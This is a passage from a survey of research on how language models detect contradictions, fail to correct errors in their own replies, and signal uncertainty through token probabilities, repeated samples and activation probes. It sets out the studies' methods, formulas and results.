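For longer texts, Li, Raheja and Kumar (2024) built ContraDoc, a collection of documents with and without self-contradictions. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 449 documents with one inconsistent sentence each and 442 with none. The documents average about 38 sentences. The model had to classify each document as consistent or inconsistent and, if it was inconsistent, list the sentences responsible.

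The listing needs its own scores. If $E$ is the set of inconsistent sentences and $\hat E$ the set that the model lists, then

$$\text{hit} = 1 \text{ if } E \subseteq \hat E, \text{ else } 0 \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap \hat E|}{|\hat E|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap \hat E|}{|E|}$$

A model that listed all 38 sentences of a document would always score a hit, but its precision would be 1/38. The overall hit rate is the share of inconsistent documents that the model flags, multiplied by its hit rate on those documents. A model that flagged 80% of them and named the right sentence in 75% of those would have an overall hit rate of 60%. ContraDoc marks only one of the two conflicting sentences, so a model that lists only the other gets no credit.

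Tan and colleagues also proposed searching a document repeatedly. The model lists the inconsistent sentences, the software deletes them, and the model searches the remaining text, repeating these steps until it lists no more. The model then rechecks all the listed sentences and keeps those it still classifies as inconsistent, always keeping at least one. In tests with GPT-4o and Llama 3.2-90B, both from 2024, this method gave better evidence overall than a single request, a vote over several samples, or a request that the model criticise its own answer.

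The method can't improve the yes-or-no verdict, because it keeps the verdict of the first request. If the model finds no inconsistency at that point, the search ends. None of the other methods was clearly better at this verdict either. Self-criticism made the Llama model flag far fewer documents, whether or not they contained an inconsistency.

### Premises that contradict each other

In the ContraDoc tests, models are told what to look for. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, instead gave models logic problems without mentioning that the premises might conflict. Each problem was a chain of rules about meaningless names: if $X_0$ then $X_1$, if $X_1$ then $X_2$, and so on up to $X_5$. The prompt also stated that $X_0$ is true and $X_2$ is false, which contradict each other under these rules. Models had to answer whether $X_5$ is true with "True", "False" or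 "Indeterminate", and "Indeterminate" was scored as correct. To find the conflict, they had to derive $X_2$, because matching words between the contradiction and the question would not reveal it.

Islam and colleagues tested 16 open models with greedy decoding. Most were almost perfect on chains without a contradiction, even with 128 rules, and many also handled short chains surrounded by 128 irrelevant rules. Seven of the models were instruction-tuned and expected to answer directly. With contradictory premises, six of these scored zero, and the seventh, Mistral Small 3.2 24B, was right once in 320 trials. They usually answered "True". The reasoning models did better, but none was reliable.

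| Reasoning model | Right overall | Contradiction before the chain | Contradiction after the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 72.5% | 75% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 72.5% | 55% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 67.5% | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.5% | 50% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.5% | 25% | 60% |
| Gemma 4 12B (QAT version) | 7.5% | 10% | 5% |

The score for each position is based on 20 trials. Four of these models did better when the contradiction came last, close to the question. But position made little difference for gpt-oss-20b, and two other large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 14B (52.5% overall) and Phi-4-reasoning-plus (47.5% overall), did better when the contradiction came first. The results do not support a general rule that models overlook early contradictions.

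The zeros are weaker evidence against the models than they seem. "True" was the right answer to every problem without a contradiction, so a program that always printed "True" would score 100% on those and 0% on the contradictory ones, close to what the instruction-tuned models scored. The prompt also never explained that "Indeterminate" covers conflicting premises, and in classical logic contradictory premises imply every statement, so "True" was a defensible answer. Islam and colleagues accept that a model may have interpreted the labels differently, and that their results do not establish whether it detected the contradiction internally. The instruction-tuned models could also write at most 128 tokens, compared with 6,144 or 8,192 for the reasoning models, so the gap between the two groups partly reflects their different token limits.

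### Frontier models as judges of conversations

That benchmark included no frontier models. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models as judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a broader task that includes contradictions. Each item is a pair of conversations about the same source document, one of which has a single flawed turn. In one of the seven types of flaw, the assistant contradicts an earlier correct claim by shifting a qualifier or reframing it. Even with both turns in view, the judge must work out whether the two claims apply under the same conditions. To get credit, it has to pick the better conversation, locate the flawed turn and name the type of flaw.

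Tang and colleagues rated judges and conversation pairs on one Elo scale, like the ratings of chess players. The chance that a judge with rating $R_j$ solves a pair with rating $R_q$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_q - R_j)/400}}$$

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first with a rating of 1959, GPT-5.5 second with 1867, and Claude Opus 4.7 eleventh with 1510. On a pair that GPT-5.5 would solve half the time, the formula gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a 63% chance of solving it, Opus 4.7 11%, and the lowest-rated judge, gpt-oss-20b (762), about 0.2%. These ratings combine all seven flaws, so they don't measure how well any model finds contradictions specifically.

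GPT-5.5 had also written the conversations. When Tang and colleagues had Opus 4.7 write them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh place and Opus 4.7 rose to third. They call this a self-preference bias, but the same model wrote both conversations in each pair, so a preference for its own writing can't explain why a judge chooses one over the other. More likely, a model recognises a flaw more easily when its own interpretation of that flaw shaped the text. GPT-5.5 had also checked the original conversations and removed pairs in which it could not confirm the intended flaw.

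Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, even with four revised prompts. Tang and colleagues suspect that Opus 4.7 reasoned too briefly, since it can choose its own reasoning effort and used only 549 tokens per pair on average. More reasoning is not enough, though, because many middling judges used 7,000 to 10,000 tokens.

### Bringing a model's contradictions into the open

A model's own text may contain no visible contradiction because it makes each claim only once. In *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) therefore had models write each claim a second time. The researchers began with encyclopedic descriptions that GPT-4, ChatGPT, Llama 2-70B and Vicuna-13B had written from memory. In one description, ChatGPT wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States.

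To trigger a contradiction, a small program reduced the sentence to a subject, a relation and an object, then removed the object. The model was given the preceding text and wrote a new sentence that filled the gap in "He; was born; _". This time ChatGPT wrote that Freeman was born in 1960. The gap keeps the new sentence on the same subject while letting the model give a different answer.

To detect contradictions, a model read both sentences with their context, explained whether they contradicted each other, and then answered yes or no. To repair a contradiction, it rewrote the original sentence without the conflicting information, which left "William T. Freeman was born in the United States." The procedure went through the text three times and then deleted any sentence that still produced a contradiction.

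When researchers asked the models to write second versions of their sentences, the new version conflicted with the original for 15.7% (GPT-4) to 22.9% (Vicuna-13B) of sentences. These figures measure disagreement between two versions of a sentence, not contradictions within the same text. Such disagreement is closer to the variation among repeated samples, which can also serve as a warning sign.

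In the detection step, the model only has to judge whether two claims conflict, since the procedure supplies both claims and the question. ChatGPT was good at this even with its own sentences. It found 83.2% of the contradictions, and 84.2% of those it reported were real. The weaker models Llama 2-70B and Vicuna-13B found only 45.8% and 25.1% of the contradictions in ChatGPT's text. When ChatGPT repaired its own descriptions, it removed 89.5% of the contradictions.

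Removing a contradiction does not supply the correct fact. Freeman was born in 1957, so both of ChatGPT's dates were wrong. In 63.1% of its contradictions, both sentences were wrong. Sometimes the repair also removes a correct claim. The PlayStation 4 was called the eighth generation of PlayStation consoles in one description and correctly described as the fourth in a second version, but the repaired sentence gave only the release year. The procedure also can't catch an error that the model repeats. Detection alone used 79 times as many tokens as writing the description and cost about four cents at 2023 prices. The models tested are now outdated. Mündler and colleagues left the search for contradictions between different parts of a text to future work.

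### The self-correction blind spot

A model that can recognise an error in a user's message may still leave the same error uncorrected in its own answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured this difference by placing the same error in the user's message or in the model's reply. A chat model's input marks which messages come from the user and which from the model, and with open models a researcher can write the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. In one example, Tsui asked what 1 + 1 is and added "The answer is 3" in one of the two positions. The model explained that the answer is 2 when the error was in the user's message, but ended its reply without a correction when the error was in its own.

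The benchmark has 286 trivial questions of this sort, 1,313 school mathematics problems whose solutions contain an error inserted by GPT-4.1, and 448 problems with errors that a language model had really made. Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{same error in the user's message})}$$

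If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message and 20% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 75%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. It was 62.8% on problems from other fields, such as logical deduction and keeping track of objects. Few closed models let users write the start of a reply, but Tsui tested two that do and found blind spots of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

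Because the error is identical in both cases, lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. But the cases differ in more than apparent authorship. A user's message calls for a response, which the model begins in a new turn, but when the error is in its own output, the model is in the middle or at the end of a reply and nothing prompts it to check. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of role from the effect of position in the conversation, so the result does not show that models are less critical of text because they recognise it as their own.

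The 64.5% figure also doesn't measure how often models overlook their own mistakes in ordinary use. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them to the user's message, so that they appeared to come from someone else. The models then corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on the share of errors that a model has the knowledge to catch, since a model may fail to correct an error in the user's message for reasons other than lack of knowledge. Still, it is much lower than a 64.5% blind spot suggests.

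### Why the errors stand

Tsui's main explanation is the training data. He counted words such as "Wait", "But" and "However", which often introduce a correction. The typical example in ordinary instruction-training datasets contained none, while the medians in two large datasets written by reasoning models were 30 and 170. People who write or choose model answers prefer polished ones, so the training data contains few answers in which a mistake is made and then corrected.

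He then fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of written reasoning, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. Nearly all the examples came from outside mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematical errors, so it had probably learned to check for errors rather than more mathematics. However, the blind spot is a ratio, so it can shrink while most errors remain. On the 448 problems with real model errors, the fine-tuned model reached the right answer 23% of the time when the error was in its own reply and 30% when it was in the user's message.

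Inserting the word "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the blind spot of the 14 models by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well. Text that follows "Wait" is likely to re-examine what came before it. The improvement is strong evidence that the models could have corrected many of these errors but did not start correcting them. But every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

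Tsui also looked for the effect inside Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. He recorded the activations at the last token of each error, averaged the difference between the two positions, and subtracted this difference while the model processed an error in its own reply. Up to a point, subtracting more of it produced more corrections, while a random change of the same size generally had little effect. A difference calculated from the school mathematics problems also worked on the other two datasets. The word "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so there seem to be at least two routes to a correction. One depends on how the text marks who is speaking, and the other on words that usually precede second thoughts.

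Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose an unsound mathematical explanation of the blind spot. They use a number $\rho$ to describe how a disturbance in the model's activations grows or fades as it generates text, and claim that a blind spot exists exactly when $\rho \geq 1$. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" ends the blind spot if the strength of its effect, $\kappa$, exceeds $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$, but the calculation in their proof leads to the opposite condition, that $\kappa$ must be smaller than this. Even if the theorem were correct as stated, the threshold would be zero or negative whenever there is a blind spot ($\rho \geq 1$), so any word with any effect would be enough, and "But" should work as well as "Wait".

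### What changes with reasoning models

If models without built-in reasoning fail mainly because they never start checking, models that have learned to write out checks should have a smaller blind spot. Tsui found that the blind spot was small in reasoning models and in some cases negative, meaning that they recovered from errors more often when the errors were in their own replies. The next table gives the share of final answers that were correct after an error in the model's own reply, averaged over the three datasets.

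| Model without reasoning | Plain | With "Wait" | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% (DeepSeek-R1-0528) |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% (Phi-4-reasoning-plus) |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% (reasoning on) |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% (reasoning on) |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% (reasoning on) |

The Qwen3 rows are the most informative because each compares a single model with itself. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-32B almost never recovered, but adding one word raised its success from 4.5% to 79.3%. Reasoning models don't recover from every error, however, since a model that starts checking still has to find the mistake. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had almost no blind spot on the problems with real model errors, but it still got just over half of them wrong in either position. It also overlooked the contradictory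 premises in more than a quarter of the trials by Islam and colleagues.

### Correction without outside feedback

Checking also carries a risk that Tsui's benchmark does not measure, since a review can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a model is right with probability $a$, and a review repairs a share $r$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of its right ones. Its accuracy changes by

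$$(1-a)\,r - a\,s$$

At 80% accuracy, the review helps only if $r$ is more than four times $s$. At 90%, $r$ must be more than nine times $s$, so the required ratio rises as the model becomes more accurate.

Researchers disagree about whether a model can pass this test without outside help, such as a program's error message or a hint that the answer is wrong. Song (2026) summarises the sceptical case in *Cross-Context Review*. Huang and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models could not reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. Kamoi and colleagues (2024) surveyed earlier work and found no case in which prompting alone had produced successful self-correction, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported that trying to self-correct sometimes turned right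 answers into wrong ones.

Tsui, by contrast, found that some models can recover from planted errors without any hint about what is wrong, and sometimes without any prompt at all. The two positions can be reconciled because the sceptics mainly studied models that were asked to review a finished answer, and developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves. Kumar and colleagues, whose work Tsui cites, trained a model over several turns to revise an answer it had already given, and DeepSeek trained R1 with rewards based on known right answers. Such models work without outside feedback when someone uses them, but they received plenty of it during training. The sceptical results fairly describe what prompting could do with the models of the time, but they do not show that self-correction is impossible. Because Tsui's tests used planted errors, they do not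 measure how much accuracy today's models gain from self-correction in ordinary use.

### Review in a fresh session

A model may check a user's text more readily than its own, so a user might paste the model's answer into a new conversation and ask for a review. Song tested this approach with Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote 30 pieces in Korean (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), and five errors were planted in each. The model then reviewed them under four conditions. The table reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported errors that were real) and recall (the share of real errors that the review found).

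| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 | Internal contradictions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 37% |
| Same session, first review | The full conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 35% |
| Fresh session with the request | The work and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 31% |
| Same session, second review | The full conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 31% |

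The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but its small lead over a single same-session review could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). In the first version of the paper, Song claimed an advantage over all three alternatives. That claim was based on the first of three runs, in which the fresh session scored 37.2%, compared with 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two runs.

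The revised conclusion also depends on excluding one run of the single same-session review. Song found that 92% of the error descriptions in that run also appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song could not confirm that they were the model's unedited output. If that run were included, the fresh session would be significantly better than every alternative.

The fresh-session reviews were also in English and the same-session reviews in Korean, while the program that matched reported errors with planted ones compared Korean keywords. It may have missed valid findings in the English reviews, which would make the fresh session look worse than it was. But Opus 4.6 may also review better in English, which would make the fresh session look better. The matching rules make the absolute scores uncertain too, so the table does not establish that the model overlooked almost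 two thirds of the contradictions.

The fresh session's advantage was smaller than Tsui's blind spot might suggest, perhaps because all of Song's conditions asked for a review. Such a request may do much of what "Wait" does, by getting the model to start checking, and the location of the text would then matter less. This is a guess, since Song did not measure the blind spot. Song also scored each review separately, so the scores don't show how many errors a fresh session would find that an earlier review had missed. For someone who wants a second review, Song's results favour a new session over a repeat in the old one.

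## Signals of uncertainty in probabilities, repeated samples and activations

A model that reviews its own answer may repeat its mistake, but researchers can also look for uncertainty in the computation behind the answer. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) order the places to look by when they arise. The model first computes activations, which are lists of numbers that each layer updates and passes on. It turns the final activations into token probabilities, and sampling turns those into text. The last stage is the text's meaning. Each stage follows from the one before, so information about the model's uncertainty can be lost along the way but not recovered. The early stages are also the hardest to use, because reading activations requires access to the model's weights, and interpreting them usually requires examples of right and wrong answers.

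### Token probability

The probability of an answer's tokens costs nothing extra, because the model computes it anyway. It is easiest to interpret when an answer can take only one form, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. In free text, the model also divides its probability among wordings. Suppose a model always gives Paris as the capital of France, but writes "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 35% of the time and "France's capital is Paris" 25% of the time. No single wording is more than 40% likely. The entropy, a standard measure of how spread out probabilities are, is

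$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i = -(0.40\ln 0.40 + 0.35\ln 0.35 + 0.25\ln 0.25) = 1.08$$

Entropy, measured here in nats, is 0 when one outcome is certain and $\ln n$ when $n$ outcomes are equally likely. A model that gave equal probability to three different cities would have an entropy of $\ln 3 = 1.10$, almost the same as this model, which names only Paris.

The length correction described earlier doesn't solve this problem. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) say in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that it has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

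Written reasoning can make token probabilities a worse signal of uncertainty. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, prompting them for step-by-step solutions. The token probabilities of the final answers had an expected calibration error between 0.68 and 0.75. A likely reason is that the model copies the result of its working with near certainty, whether or not the working is sound.

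### Asking the model whether its answer is true

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced two signals that researchers still use as baselines. For one of them, P(True), the model is given a question and a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is true. The confidence is the probability of the token "True". Because the model chooses between only two replies, the probability isn't split among different wordings of the same answer. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues tested, the prompt also includes other answers sampled from the model and up to 20 example questions with the correct verdicts.

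Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict, from the question alone, the probability that it would answer correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". An operator could use this prediction to send hard questions elsewhere without generating an answer first, but training the model to make it requires questions with known answers.

P(True) takes some care to compute. The method in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) requests the 20 most probable tokens and looks up "True" among them. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of several spellings, because "True", "TRUE" and "True" with a space in front can be different tokens. If a provider returns no probabilities, *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes a variant that asks the model many times and counts how often it replies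 "True".

Asking the model an extra question can still give a poor signal. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* reports a Brier score of 0.360 for this kind of check with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The average token probability scored 0.427. Both are worse than the 0.25 the model would get by reporting 50% confidence every time.

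Models also tend to approve their own answers. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B about 7,200 trivia questions and then had it judge each of its answers. It confirmed 98% of the right answers but also 68% of the wrong ones. Its approval is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, but the answers it rejects are usually wrong.

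### Agreement among samples

Wang and colleagues (2023) popularised self-consistency voting. The model answers a question several times at a temperature above 0, and the most common final answer wins, however the individual chains of thought reached it. The share of samples that agree with the winner can also serve as a confidence, as Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, uses it:

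$$c = \frac{\text{samples that give the most common answer}}{\text{all samples}}$$

If seven of ten sampled solutions to a mathematics problem give 12 as the final answer, majority voting selects 12 with a confidence of 0.7. Voting needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or option letters.

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to longer passages. The model responds to the same request several times, and a checker compares each sentence of the original response with the other responses. A sentence is more likely to be false if the other responses contradict it or don't support it.

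The checker can be another language model or something much simpler. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later framework of this kind, includes a module that only counts words. It estimates the probability of a word $t$ from the sampled responses and the response under test:

$$\hat p(t) = \frac{\text{count}(t) + 1}{N + |V|}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of words and $|V|$ is the number of distinct words. Adding 1 to every count keeps rare words from getting a probability of zero, and the module also pools words with very similar meanings. A date or name that the other versions don't mention gets a low probability and stands out. Word counts can't reveal a false claim made up of familiar words, such as one that reverses which company bought the other.

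### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues developed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. When they used identical instructions to ask a model about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, at a temperature of 1.
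2. Compare each answer with the first member of every existing group. If the two have the same meaning, the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. If the token probabilities are not available, use each group's share of the samples instead.
4. Calculate the entropy over the groups:

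$$SE = -\sum_i P(C_i)\ln P(C_i)$$

In the second step, two answers count as having the same meaning if each implies the other in the context of the question. "She was born in Lyon" implies "She was born in France", but not the reverse, so the two belong in different groups. A second language model makes these judgements. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 because it agreed well with human raters.

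Suppose that a model answers ten times when a certain bridge opened. Six answers say 1932 in one wording or another, three say 1934 and one says 1923. Counting samples gives

$$SE = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.307 + 0.361 + 0.230 \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

The maximum entropy for ten samples is $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats, when all ten have different meanings. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides by this maximum to make scores from different numbers of samples comparable, which here gives 0.39. The entropy also depends on how the minority answers are split. If the other four samples had named four different years, it would rise to 1.23 nats, but the voting confidence would remain 0.6. However, the entropy applies to the question rather than to a particular answer, so a user who received "1923" would see the same 0.90 as one who received "1932".

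Farquhar and colleagues compared the signals on five sets of questions, using six open models from 2023 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for ordinary entropy over wordings, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations. Semantic entropy worked about as well when computed from sample counts as from sample probabilities.

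A long text contains many claims, and a new sample may mention different ones. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer every question three more times. They then averaged the entropy over each claim's questions. On 150 claims about 21 people, this average separated true claims from false ones better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

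Most of the new errors come from the grouping step. When Llama 2-70B dated the launch of a television service once to "1998" and twice to "1 October 1998", the method put these answers in separate groups and reported uncertainty, although they were compatible. The opposite mistake, merging answers that differ, hides real disagreement. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found language models about 94% accurate at grouping answers to short factual questions. Their most common error was to put long-winded refusals in separate groups.

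### When every sample repeats the same mistake

If all ten samples date the bridge to 1934, they form one group with probability 1, and the entropy is $-1 \ln 1 = 0$. This is the lowest possible score, whether or not the bridge opened in 1934. Voting would also give 1934 a confidence of 100%. If the date is wrong, more samples don't help when they repeat the error. Farquhar and colleagues don't intend their method to detect such errors, but a user can't tell in advance which kind of error a model will make.

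Tan and colleagues measured how much this matters on the self-consistent errors described earlier, for which all 16 answers had the same wrong meaning. They tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. The table gives the range of AUROC across the eight combinations of model and question set.

| Signal | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
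|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Among signals that need no training on labelled answers, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that varied between samples and the worst at detecting errors that didn't. It can do worse than chance on these self-consistent errors because they never vary, while right answers sometimes do, so the errors look more certain. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* suggests that token probability could in principle catch an error that the model repeats, since the model might still assign it a low probability, but in Tan and colleagues' results it rarely worked well on these models.

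The activations retained more information. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematics question given to a tiny model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. All its samples agreed on a wrong answer, but its activations resembled those that accompany uncertain answers. The probes in the table are better evidence than this single example, although they too did worse on self-consistent errors.

Different models rarely give the same wrong answer, so a second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues fed each answer to a second model, trained a probe on its activations, and took a weighted average of this probe's score and the original probe's score. For probes trained on the other question set, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.79 and 0.88. A second model with only 3 billion parameters improved detection for Qwen2.5-7B, and one with 70 billion improved it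 more. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports a similar benefit in programming. GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B each often wrote the same faulty program repeatedly, and pooling samples from different models made this false agreement much rarer.

### Probes for correctness

A linear probe predicts from a model's activations whether an answer is right. Let $h$ be the activations at one layer and one token, often the last token of the answer. The probe computes

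$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Researchers find the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ by fitting them to answers already marked right or wrong. The vector $w$ points in a direction in the space of activations, and the further an activation lies in that direction, the more likely the answer is to be right. A trained probe needs only a single pass through the model.

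In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones in 11 open models, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (14 billion). The questions came from TruthfulQA, whose false answers reflect popular misconceptions. The probes had an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97, well above the scores for P(True) and semantic entropy. A simpler rule worked almost as well. Within a space of two to eight dimensions, it averages the activations for right answers and for wrong ones, then assigns each new answer to the nearer average. Shifting the activations of Qwen2-7B along the probe's direction changed its hallucination rate by 9.1 percentage points, so the direction also affects the model's output.

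The advantage disappeared on ordinary questions, where the probes only matched the output-based signals. The probes also read answers from the dataset rather than ones the models had written, so these scores don't measure how well they would monitor a model in use. A probe trained on one set of questions did at best a little better than guessing on others, with an AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66. Training on several sets at once raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least 1 billion parameters. The activation classifier that Farquhar and colleagues tested also did poorly on questions unlike those it was trained on. A probe therefore suits an operator who has labelled examples resembling the questions users will ask.

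### The gap between the internal signal and stated confidence

Even when a probe can find a good estimate of a model's accuracy in its activations, the model often doesn't use that estimate when it states its confidence. Miao and Ungar investigated why in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In one prompt, they asked only for an answer. A probe used the activations from this prompt to predict how often the model would get the question right in 50 attempts, and for Qwen2.5-7B its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual rate. In a second prompt, they asked only how confident the model was that it could answer the question, and another probe predicted the stated number.

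They then compared the directions of the two probes by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In Qwen2.5-7B it stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but does not use it when stating its confidence.

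Near-zero similarity is only weak evidence that the two signals are unrelated, because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal. To allow for this, Miao and Ungar extracted ten directions for each signal instead of one. The average angle between the two sets was 76° to 80°, about the same as for random sets. But two orthogonal probes can still give correlated readings if the activations tend to vary along both directions together. The similarity also depends on how the directions are defined. When Miao and Ungar defined each one as the difference between the average activations of two groups (high and low confidence, or high and low accuracy), the similarity rose to 0.26 at one layer.

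With a third prompt, which asked for both a confidence and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar attribute this "reasoning contamination" to interference from problem-solving. But the prompt told the model to state its confidence first, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so written reasoning can't have caused the reversal. The instruction to solve the problem may have.

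The steering test checks whether the confidence direction affects what the model writes. Miao and Ungar used 11 instructions to make the model express high or low confidence about the same questions, and took the average difference in activations as a steering vector. They added a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model stated its confidence. On competition mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 18% with strong downward steering and 86% with strong upward steering. A vector calculated from mathematics questions also shifted stated confidence on trivia and general knowledge, though only slightly in Qwen2.5-7B.

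Finally, they combined the accuracy probe with steering. For each question, the probe supplied a target number, and the software chose the amount of steering that should make the model state it. Expected calibration error on the mathematics questions fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These results show that the probe's estimates were good and that steering can make a model state them. An operator who only wants a calibrated number could display the probe's estimate without steering. Miao and Ungar leave open whether the two directions are orthogonal in larger models.

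### When the model computes its confidence

Other experiments located when a model computes the confidence it states. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a question and its own answer, then a line break, then a request to rate its confidence. The model could compute its confidence when it reads the request, or compute it as the answer ends and retrieve it later. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows.

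The evidence suggests that the model computes its confidence early. Replacing the line-break activations of a high-confidence answer with those of a low-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, even though the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. Swapping activations at the next token had no such effect.

They also traced the route by blocking attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens. With a short prompt, blocking access to the question and answer from the position that produces the rating changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control test. Blocking that position's access to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break's access to the answer changed about 20%, with the effect occurring at earlier layers. So the model gathers information from the answer, stores it at the line break and retrieves it when it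 states its confidence.

This is unlikely to be the only route, since each block left most ratings unchanged. With a longer prompt, cutting off the line break had no effect, perhaps because other tokens had already passed the information on. Kumaran and colleagues consider storage and retrieval the main mechanism but not the only one. They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and, in the experiments they repeated, in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model.

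Stated confidence also reflects more than token probability. In Gemma, six measures based on token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the line-break activations explained 38%. The later study of error detection by Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues supports this. Among Gemma's wrong answers, token probability didn't predict which ones the model would reject on review (AUROC 0.48), but stated confidence did (0.74), and a probe at the line break predicted this better still. The same probe only slightly predicted whether a revised answer would be right (0.61).

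These results indicate that stated confidence reflects an evaluation of the answer, whereas Miao and Ungar found that it is detached from accuracy. Both can be true, because Miao and Ungar asked for confidence before their models had an answer to evaluate. Their models were also much smaller than Gemma 3 27B. Together, the experiments suggest that users should ask for confidence after the answer, but neither study compares the two orders directly. Neither settles whether a model can read its own signal better than another model could.

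### The signals on the same questions

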